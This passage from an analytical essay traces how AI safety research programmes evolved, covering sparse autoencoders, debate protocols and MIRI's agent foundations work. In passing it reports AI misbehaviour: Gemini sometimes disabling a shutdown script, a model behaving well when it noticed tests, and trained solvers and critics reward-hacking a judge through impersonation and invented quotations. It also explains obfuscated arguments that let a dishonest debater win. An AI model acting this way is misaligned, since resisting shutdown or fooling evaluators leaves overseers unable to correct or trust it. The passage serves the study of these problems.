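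Thomas Heap and colleagues raised a different worry in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. The latents' automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models, because an SAE can pick up some of the structure of the text itself, even after the text has passed through a random network. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, and much of the early evidence was of this kind. The result doesn't show that latents in trained models are illusions, since random models can't explain why fixing a latent's value makes Claude talk about a bridge.

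In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations. They looked at conditions where SAEs ought to help, such as scarce data or wrong labels. On average, classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary ones in every condition. SAEs did better on some individual datasets, so the team also added them to a set of ordinary methods and picked the best method for each task. This did not consistently beat choosing from the ordinary methods alone.

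These critics were insiders. Two of the authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had worked on the gated and JumpReLU designs, and the lead authors did the work in Nanda's stream of the MATS training programme. They wrote in their account of the project that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Repeatedly, an SAE looked promising until they found a stronger method to compare it with.

DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, ran its own test. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise users with harmful intentions, using 4,046 examples. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safety training) that had not appeared in training. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. But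 an ordinary linear classifier on the raw activations reached an AUROC of over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE version, with about 20 latents, fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on these prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

One reason for the failure may be that the SAE discarded information that mattered mainly on the unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts.

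The test had also been slightly unfair to SAEs. An early version of the data contained questions only among the harmless prompts, which the researchers noticed because one of the most useful latents responded to question marks. They cleaned the data, which helped the ordinary classifier too. They also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should have won, since "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. In Lakatos's terms, they had derived a new prediction from the programme and it failed. But the fault could lie in the SAE, the concept or the reasoning behind the prediction.

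They decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They said their own results alone would not have justified this, and cited the work by Kantamneni and by Wu, and a negative result on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Their main concern was how few clear successes so much effort had produced.

### Circuits at Anthropic, proxy tasks at DeepMind

Anthropic's next major work followed the plan from 2020. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues published a method for tracing circuits, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method uses a *cross-layer transcoder* in place of an SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the output a layer's neurons will produce from them, and the cross-layer version also predicts effects on later layers. Researchers can then draw a graph of which features affect which others on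 a given prompt.

Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which then helped activate features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When writing rhyming verse, it often activated candidate rhymes before starting the line. These results extend the idea of circuits to a language model. *Zoom In* had described circuits only in image models, though its authors believed their claims hold generally. The method has serious limits. It relies on an approximate copy of the model, doesn't explain how the model directs its attention, and gave a satisfying picture for only a minority of the prompts the team tried.

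Some of the team's later work revised the agenda's assumptions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its position in a line of text along a curve in activation space, and that many features each cover a piece of this curve. This complicates the claim that features are simply directions. However, Elhage and colleagues had already discussed multidimensional features in a 2022 appendix, so the problem was not a surprise.

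Other work at Anthropic came from practical need. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in some existing tests had dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at noticing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Lindsey's team subtracted the direction in its activations that represented this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This problem counts as an outside occasion because it arose from a new model and a release date, not from the plan of 2022 or the failure of an SAE. SAE features did no better here than a simple direction computed from examples.

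DeepMind's team changed course much more sharply. Google DeepMind had earlier named two main goals for the team, to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. By the end of 2025, the team described a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to *pragmatic interpretability*. Under the new approach, researchers should start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a *proxy task* for measuring progress, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) presented the change that December in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

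One of the team's examples shows how far this can lead from the old plan. Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they stopped without looking inside the model.

The DeepMind team is better described as having left the plan than as having made a creative shift, the kind of change that Lakatos thought could rescue a degenerating programme. Pauli's principle changed the programme in atomic physics and then solved further problems in that field. The DeepMind team instead changed what counts as success, and its approach no longer depends on any particular theory of how models represent concepts. The team says this approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability.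 However, it kept SAEs as a tool for finding unexpected things in a model and did not rule out that others would succeed with the original goal.

The pivot had critics from both sides. One commenter on the post had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and thought the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another worried that researchers who justify each project by its expected impact will miss the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton having to predict how mechanics would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that work on understanding models cannot survive if it also has to beat methods that ignore their internals, because improving the measured score will replace understanding as the goal.

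By 2026 the original plan still had followers. A review by Barez and colleagues lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field, and devotes a section to models whose features or weights are sparse from the start. Building such models was another of the routes named in 2022, though *Towards Monosemanticity* had judged an early form of it inadequate. The review also has a long section on the failure modes of SAEs, including latents that never activate and dictionaries that change when researchers repeat the training.

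### Thirteen works by origin and content gain

The table classifies thirteen of the works above using the five origins. All thirteen study superposition or use sparse dictionaries, and all build on earlier work in the series. The table omits AxBench because it tests the method from outside, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* because it is a statement of strategy. Each entry is one reading of the evidence. It is too early to judge content gain for works published after September 2024.

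| Work | Origin and reason | Content gain and reason | How a fair critic might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Difficulty in the plan: superposition hid the features that circuits consist of | Yes: it implied more interpretable directions than neurons, and later teams found them | Reactive: polysemantic neurons had already refuted the hope that neurons are features |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Dated plan: the 2022 paper named dictionary learning | Yes: others found interpretable latents in much larger models | Not by the founders, so it belongs only in the wider count |
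| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | Dated plan, as above | Yes, as above | Reactive: the team had seen another planned route fail |
| Gated SAEs, 2024 | Difficulty in the plan: nobody had claimed that *L*₁ gives latents the right values | No: better reconstruction, with no clear benefit elsewhere | Reactive: Wright and Sharkey had reported the fault |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024 | Dated plan: it took the method to a large model | Yes: it suggested that latents could reveal safety problems, and a later team used them to find a hidden goal | Weak gain: simpler methods often steer better |
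| JumpReLU SAEs, 2024 | Difficulty in the plan, as for gated SAEs | No, as for gated SAEs | Reactive, as for gated SAEs |
| *A is for Absorption*, 2024 | Negative result by members: latents missed cases they seemed to cover | Yes: it blamed sparsity combined with nested concepts, and Matryoshka training reduced the problem | Difficulty in the plan: nobody had claimed that latents miss nothing |
| Heap and colleagues, 2025 | Negative result by members: several authors had published on SAEs | Too early | Negative result by outsiders: none belonged to the teams that set the plan |
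| Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Negative result by members: expected benefits did not appear | Too early, though Smith and colleagues saw the same pattern on another task | Outside occasion: they set out to find a success |
| Matryoshka SAEs, 2025 | Negative result by members: absorption | Too early: so far the gain is mostly the repair | Difficulty in the plan, as for absorption |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | Negative result by members: a prediction about unfamiliar prompts failed | Too early | Outside occasion: they wanted to decide where to put their effort |
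| Circuit tracing, 2025 | Dated plan: *Zoom In* named circuits | Too early | Creative shift: the transcoder replaced the SAE |
| Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026 | Negative result by outsiders: AxBench | Too early: nobody has tested their claim that high sparsity may not matter for steering | Little room for dispute |

On this reading, six of the thirteen works are reactive. The number would rise to ten if every dispute in the last column that affects the share went against the agenda, and fall to two if every one went in its favour. A range of 15 to 77 per cent is too wide to be useful as a measurement. Most of the disagreement is about whether early SAE researchers had claimed that latents are accurate and complete or only hoped so.

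The first six works in the table are all self-set, and six of the last seven are reactive. One would expect this pattern from a programme whose plan is exhausted, but the selection exaggerates it, because the table covers turning points and so includes most of the famous failures and few of the ordinary papers. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety listed 44 outputs on sparse coding for a single year, whereas the table has only five works from 2025.

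Two findings depend less on these choices. Only one of the thirteen works took its problem from a result by people who had never worked on SAEs. The agenda's most effective critics were largely people who had built SAEs, although outsiders' results also helped to persuade DeepMind.

Of the seven works old enough to judge, five show content gain. The two that don't, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, are the repairs to shrinkage. They removed shrinkage and improved a score, but at the end of 2025 some of the people who designed them could not say what the better score had taught them about language models. The absorption paper also started from a fault, but it explained the fault in a way that others could test.

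## What happened to the debate agenda after its own authors found a flaw?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two systems argue about the answer, and a person or a weaker system decides which won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* and listed problems for later work. Two years later, Christiano and a colleague reported that a dishonest debater can often win with an argument whose mistake nobody can find.

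### The game and the analogy

In the simplest version, both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Developers would train a system by having it play both sides. After training, they would need only its opening answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said only experiments could settle. In their example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The agents chose this line of dispute because they expected it to decide the matter, so the judge never hears the other arguments about the two places.

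To estimate how much a weak judge could learn in this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Each extra move by the agents lets this judge settle a wider class of problems:

| Moves before the judge decides | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
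|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| One | some move *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept | NP |
| Two | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accept whatever the reply *y* | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number, taken in turn | the first agent can force *H* to accept | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. According to the theorem, any such problem can be debated before a polynomial-time judge that will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

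Suppose, for example, that an agent claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the two halves. The true counts are 15 and 10, so the agent has to lie about at least one half, perhaps by claiming 11 primes between 50 and 100. The opponent picks that half, and the agent must split it again. After about seven splits they disagree about a single number, such as 91, and the judge only has to check that 91 = 7 × 13. For numbers up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

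The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and didn't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time if the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if it did not.

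The paper ends with five areas for future work:

1. richer theoretical models, since the existing one has error-free judges and debaters with unlimited computing power;
2. experiments with people on moral questions where the judge is biased;
3. machine-learning experiments that imitate features of human judges;
4. debate in ordinary language with real people;
5. the interaction between debate and other safety methods.

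Elsewhere in the paper, Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater intelligence. They also left open how to debate a process with random steps, where a liar could choose outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely together. This is a plan with a known date, although its first item is broad enough to cover much of the theory anyone might write about debate.

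### A mistake that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported tests in which people debated physics questions before judges who knew little physics, and described several faults they fixed during these tests. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. New rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the time of the statement. In the tests with people, a teammate played the copy.

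They found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. She picks another claim, A, that both sides think is about 50 per cent likely to be true. She then argues in two steps, first that A is true and second that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. If A is true, the second step fails because F is false. If A is false, the first step fails, while the second counts as true under the usual rules of logic.

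She can split each step in two in the same way, which gives four steps with one mistake among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and still only one is wrong. Her honest opponent knows that F is false, so he knows that there is a mistake, but he can only give each step roughly a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance she would have to check 973, which is the work that debate was supposed to spare her.

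The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest one may look the same as a dishonest one. Every step she checks in an honest argument will be right, but a dishonest opponent can still insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

They concluded that if the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class of problems that is probably much smaller than PSPACE. For these problems, a debater can write out a complete proof, and the judge can check it in polynomial time using random choices. A reader of the post proposed having both debaters write out their full arguments in advance. A reply agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

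The flaw was already partly known. Barnes and Christiano noted that Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require more computing power than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano discovered that people could regularly exploit this limit in ordinary language, in a way that is hard to distinguish from honest argument.

### Two protocols for limited debaters

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against an opponent with far more. They also extended the result to processes with random steps, which the 2018 paper had left open. But the honest debater must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. This requirement avoids obfuscation because the debaters no longer break the argument into ever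 smaller claims that neither has worked out.

The drawback is that the version of a calculation that people can check may be far too long to produce, even if the AI's own version is short, as the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. If the checkable version's length grows as the cube of the AI's, for instance, 1,000 steps become a billion. Debaters then need to explore a small part of the long argument, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

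*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed what the opponent has to do. A *prover* breaks the main claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward only for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error.

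The estimator can therefore win without finding the mistake. Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 25 per cent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover does the same again, the error shrinks to about 6 points, and after five rounds it is below 0.1 points. The prover gets almost no reward for an argument whose mistake she cannot find.

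An honest prover needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because ten 1 per cent risks can add up to 10 per cent. By contrast, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and someone concludes that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

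For a debate of *d* levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two bounds on the prover's average reward:

- if she answers honestly and has a stable argument whose subclaims she can all solve, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does;
- if she answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, a suitable estimator can hold her to *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where more computing power makes η smaller.

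With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover who is right 80 per cent of the time earns at most 0.05 + η. So the honest prover earns more if η is below 0.0125.

The second bound holds even for unstable arguments, so a dishonest prover can't gain by obfuscating. But an honest prover may lose if every argument she knows is unstable, so judges may reject some truths. A long mathematical proof, for example, can be unstable when each step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts of an argument, while debate could handle the less exact parts. The stability condition is like the one that the pupils in *Proofs and Refutations* added to their theorem after the picture frame had refuted it.

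Two further limits affect its practical use. First, the computation the estimator requires includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. Second, the authors proved only that a suitable estimator exists. Their construction uses the correct answers, so nobody could carry it out, and training would have to find the estimator some other way.

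The definition of stability also caused an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. Three researchers found and corrected the error, then became co-authors. Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of the protocol. They had language models answer questions about long texts and matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but reported that the incentives still failed.

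### Experiments with people and language models

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. The debaters can read and quote the text, but the judge can't read it all. The 2018 paper had suggested this kind of setup, which gives debaters extra knowledge in place of extra intelligence.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges human-written arguments for competing answers, first without replies and then with one round of replies. Neither version made the judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let skilled human debaters argue at greater length. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debates between copies of the language model GPT-4 didn't show this advantage.

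Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with AI debaters. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, up from 60 per cent when they answered without the text or a debate, and AI judges rose from 48 to 76 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from seeing quotations. A debater who can quote the decisive sentence has little need for a long argument, so these experiments hardly test obfuscation.

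Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind added questions on mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate still beat consultancy, though by less than on the reading questions. The results were mixed when they compared debate with letting the judge answer directly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to tasks with checkable answers in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the same work, that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Results also varied by judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In figures not adjusted for the judge's beliefs before the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while Claude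 Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95. The evidence for the fall is weaker (*p* = 0.068, against 0.044 for the rise). Still, debate seems to need a fairly good judge, and the 2018 theorem assumed a perfect one.

### Training systems to debate

These studies mostly tested debate as an aid to judges, but Irving and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train systems. Early debate training by Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) at Anthropic did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, claimed the first success, again on reading questions.

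*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports a more realistic test. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model is trained on rewards based on another model's verdicts. The trained model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. In the debate condition, a copy of the trained model acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

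Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. By late in training, almost all of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without the critic and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Keeping accuracy from falling matters more than the small gain in the peak, because developers can't tell when to stop training if a task has no known answers.

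The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the team limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training. They also describe another group whose solver became more accurate even as its critic increasingly misled the judge.

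The tricks the DeepMind team describe are crude persuasion rather than obfuscated arguments. Their debates lasted only two or three turns and did not break claims down repeatedly, so obfuscation had little chance to appear, and the results don't show that the flaw found in 2020 is harmless. The results do show that the judge's errors can spoil debate training long before hidden mistakes in long arguments become a problem.

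### Thirteen works by origin

The table uses the five origins from the earlier procedure and treats the 2018 paper as the plan. It covers selected works and counts the two studies by Parrish's group as one. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, who leads part of this research, calls his agenda a fork of the 2018 line, so a table limited to the founders' own papers would be much shorter.

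| Work | Origin and reason | How a fair critic might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Negative result by members: their own tests defeated the protocol | Dated plan: the 2018 paper had asked for such tests without promising success |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Dated plan: ordinary language and human judges | Outside occasion: a new set of reading questions made the test easy |
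| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Dated plan: debaters know more than the judge | Reactive: earlier debates had not helped |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Dated plan: limited computing power and random steps | Reactive: it also avoids obfuscated arguments |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Dated plan, as for Michael, with AI debaters | Reactive: GPT-4 debaters had not helped |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Dated plan: debaters are more capable, not just better informed | Outside occasion: suitable test questions already existed |
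| Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024 | Dated plan: training by self-play | Reactive: earlier training had not helped |
| *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025 | Dated plan: questions of value | Outside occasion: it is mainly about the debaters' beliefs |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | Negative result by members: obfuscated arguments | Dated plan: limited computing power |
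| Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026 | Dated plan: a weak judge with stronger debaters | Reactive: earlier gains outside reading were small |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Dated plan: training by self-play | Outside occasion: developers increasingly use AI judges in training |
| Guan and Hou | Dated plan: the theorists wanted experiments based on their protocol | Little room for dispute |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026 | Dated plan: whether people are good enough judges | Outside occasion: new models to compare |

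On this reading, two of the thirteen works are reactive. The number would be seven if every dispute were resolved against the agenda, and zero if every one were resolved in its favour. So the years of work on obfuscation made up much of the theory of debate but little of the experimental work, which mostly consisted of tests proposed in the 2018 paper.

### A plan at work or a plan displaced?

Those who see a plan at work can point out that the founders named the problem in 2018, when they wrote that their model gave debaters unlimited computing power and asked for a better model. The unlimited debater was a deliberate simplification, like Newton's fixed sun. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found what goes wrong without it by running a kind of test the founders had also listed. On this reading, their result made a planned problem more precise. Doubly-efficient debate then removed the simplification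 for arguments short enough to write out, and prover–estimator debate extended this to stable arguments that may be longer.

The argument that the plan was displaced starts from the same sentence of the 2018 paper, which names two omissions: limits on the debaters' computing power and errors by the judge. After 2020 the theorists worked mainly on computing power, but in the 2026 DeepMind experiments the critic won by exploiting the judge's errors. Moral questions with biased human judges, the second item on the list, also received little attention. Barnes and Christiano had no repair to offer in 2020 and were already considering other approaches to the questions that debate might not reach. The plan for "richer theoretical models" is also so broad that almost any theoretical repair would seem to be part of it.

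The dates support the first reading of where the problem came from, because the founders had named the false assumption before anyone exploited it. They don't explain why theorists took up computing power before judges' errors. The 2018 list is unordered, so the 2020 result is the most likely reason.

It is harder to credit the theory with a gain in content. The only reported end-to-end test of prover–estimator debate failed, and it is too early to say whether the theory or the training was at fault. The best evidence of progress is the DeepMind result, which supports the founders' hope that an opponent can keep a trained system more honest than a judge can alone. So far, that result holds only in mathematics and with a limit on the critic's words.

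In a post about that study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the next problems they will work on are tasks without checkable answers and critics that fool the judge. The work on critics will respond to a failure that the agenda's researchers found in their own experiments, but it will also address the judge's errors, which have been on its list of problems since 2018.

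## Do theoretical agendas keep to the problems they announce?

Theorists who prove results about idealised agents run few experiments that could upset their plans, so one might expect them to keep to those plans. Two research groups make it possible to check this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit mentioned earlier for keeping its research private, published a list of open problems in 2014. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, published one problem and a procedure for attacking it.

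### Fourteen problems from 2014

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the plan on 23 December, with a supporting paper on each of six topics. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the topics into fourteen technical problems and added a philosophical one about moral uncertainty. The version under this title is a later revision that cites papers from 2015, so the six topics were set by December 2014, but the wording of the problems may be later.

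Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered specifically for safety, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI system. They compared their aim to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of perfect chess as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but programmers learned from the description what their practical shortcuts were approximating.

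For several years MIRI also predicted how much progress it would make in each area and then graded the result on a scale where 1 means "limited", 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". The grades below come from its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

| Topic and number of problems | What the problems ask, in brief | Grades for 2015, 2016, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models (2) | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? | 5, 5, 2 (graded with logical uncertainty) |
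| Logical uncertainty (2) | How likely is a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved? | as above |
| Decision theory (2) | What would have happened if a deterministic program had chosen differently? | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection (2) | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | 3, 4, 4 |
| Error tolerance (3) | What would make an agent accept correction and limit its effects on the world? | 1, 1, 2 |
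| Value specification (3) | How can an agent learn what its operators want? | 1, 2, 1 |

### What logical induction solved

The high grade for 2016 reflects *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published that September. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the problem with this assumption by describing a box that contains a complicated machine, which drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to work out where the ball will land.

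*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the solution as a stock market. Every mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets a price for each share, which is its probability that the statement is true, while a slow process proves more theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a bounded amount.

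Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 60 cents and its negation at 50. A trader sells one share of each for $1.10 and later pays out $1, because one of the two is true. If the reasoner never corrected such prices, the trader could repeat the trade and earn ten cents each time. Or suppose the reasoner keeps pricing claims that some far-off digit of π is a 7 at 30 cents. About one such digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these claims gains 20 cents a share on average. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, unless a fast strategy can predict the digits better than that.

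"Logical Induction" (2016) went a long way towards solving both of the agenda's listed problems on logical uncertainty. The first was how a limited reasoner could approximate a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, and a logical inductor's prices converge to such a distribution. The second was to find a satisfactory starting distribution that a computer can approximate. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown in 2013 that no computer could approximate one attractive candidate, and Soares and Fallenstein cited this result when they posed the problem, so a negative result helped to shape the agenda. The 2016 paper's question still counts as self-set, because a reader of the agenda could have predicted it.

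The guarantee concerns only the long run. It puts no useful limit on how wrong today's prices are, and the paper's algorithm is far too slow for practical use. MIRI's *2018 Update* described the result as an interesting hint about how real reasoners might handle mathematical facts, and said MIRI was now "a little less confused".

A mathematical result comes closest to a confirmed prediction when it proves useful outside the problem it was built for. Logical induction has at least one such use. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI research associate Vanessa Kosoy showed that the same methods help with ordinary sequence prediction, which doesn't involve logic.

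### Problems regrouped, and one added

In 2017 Garrabrant sorted the agenda into four problems, which he and Demski explained in *Embedded Agency* (2019), first published as a series of posts in 2018. Unlike a chess program, which is outside the board it reasons about, an embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to change, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and its own parts may work against one another.

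Decision theory remained a separate topic. Logical uncertainty and the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner became "embedded world-models". Most of the work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification became "robust delegation".

This last merger made MIRI's forecasts look better than they were, as MIRI itself pointed out. For 2016, it had predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection and a 3 for each of the other two areas. Vingean reflection scored 4, and the others scored 1 and 2. Under the merged heading, the prediction became 3 and the result 4. The two areas closest to what most people mean by AI safety, getting AI to accept correction and to want the right things, had made the least progress.

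Vingean reflection did better, partly because work on one listed problem helped with another. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove and is deciding whether to approve a successor that does the same. A natural argument for approval is that anything the successor proves is true. If both use the same logic, the agent has to prove within that logic that whatever the logic proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only if it also proves *P*. A system that proved this for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

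Sam Eisenstat of MIRI solved a version of this problem for agents that use logical induction. His result shows the kind of cumulative order Lakatos admired in Newton's models. Nate Soares also reported that he had "stumbled across" a solution to the original version while working on something else. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) still called his paper forthcoming.

The fourth problem, *subsystem alignment*, was new. It concerns parts of an AI system that pursue their own goals. MIRI took it up after several discussions, including an essay by Christiano, then outside MIRI, about an ideal predictor that considers every possible program. He argued that some simple programs might contain agents who would bias the predictions to serve their own ends. Soares and Fallenstein had praised this kind of predictor for the insight it gave, without claiming that it was safe. By the tests used for the other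 agendas, the problem therefore counts as a difficulty met in carrying out the plan, although a critic could call it a negative result by an outsider.

The unplanned problem may have led to the most testable work. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, argued that a trained system may acquire a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still headed right. The experiment only partly supports the warning, because Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that search for ways to reach a goal, and an agent can learn to go right without searching.

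In 2018 MIRI graded the progress in its published work at 2 for decision theory (it had predicted 3), 1 for embedded world-models (predicted 3), 1 for robust delegation (predicted 2) and 2 for subsystem alignment (as predicted). It warned that these grades did not measure its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than expected. It made no predictions for 2019.

### Why MIRI changed direction

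Most of the private research followed a second set of directions. MIRI began these in 2017 because its view of the wider strategic situation had changed, which was a reason from outside the research itself. The researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand than today's machine learning, and they wrote software to test their ideas. In November 2018 MIRI wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

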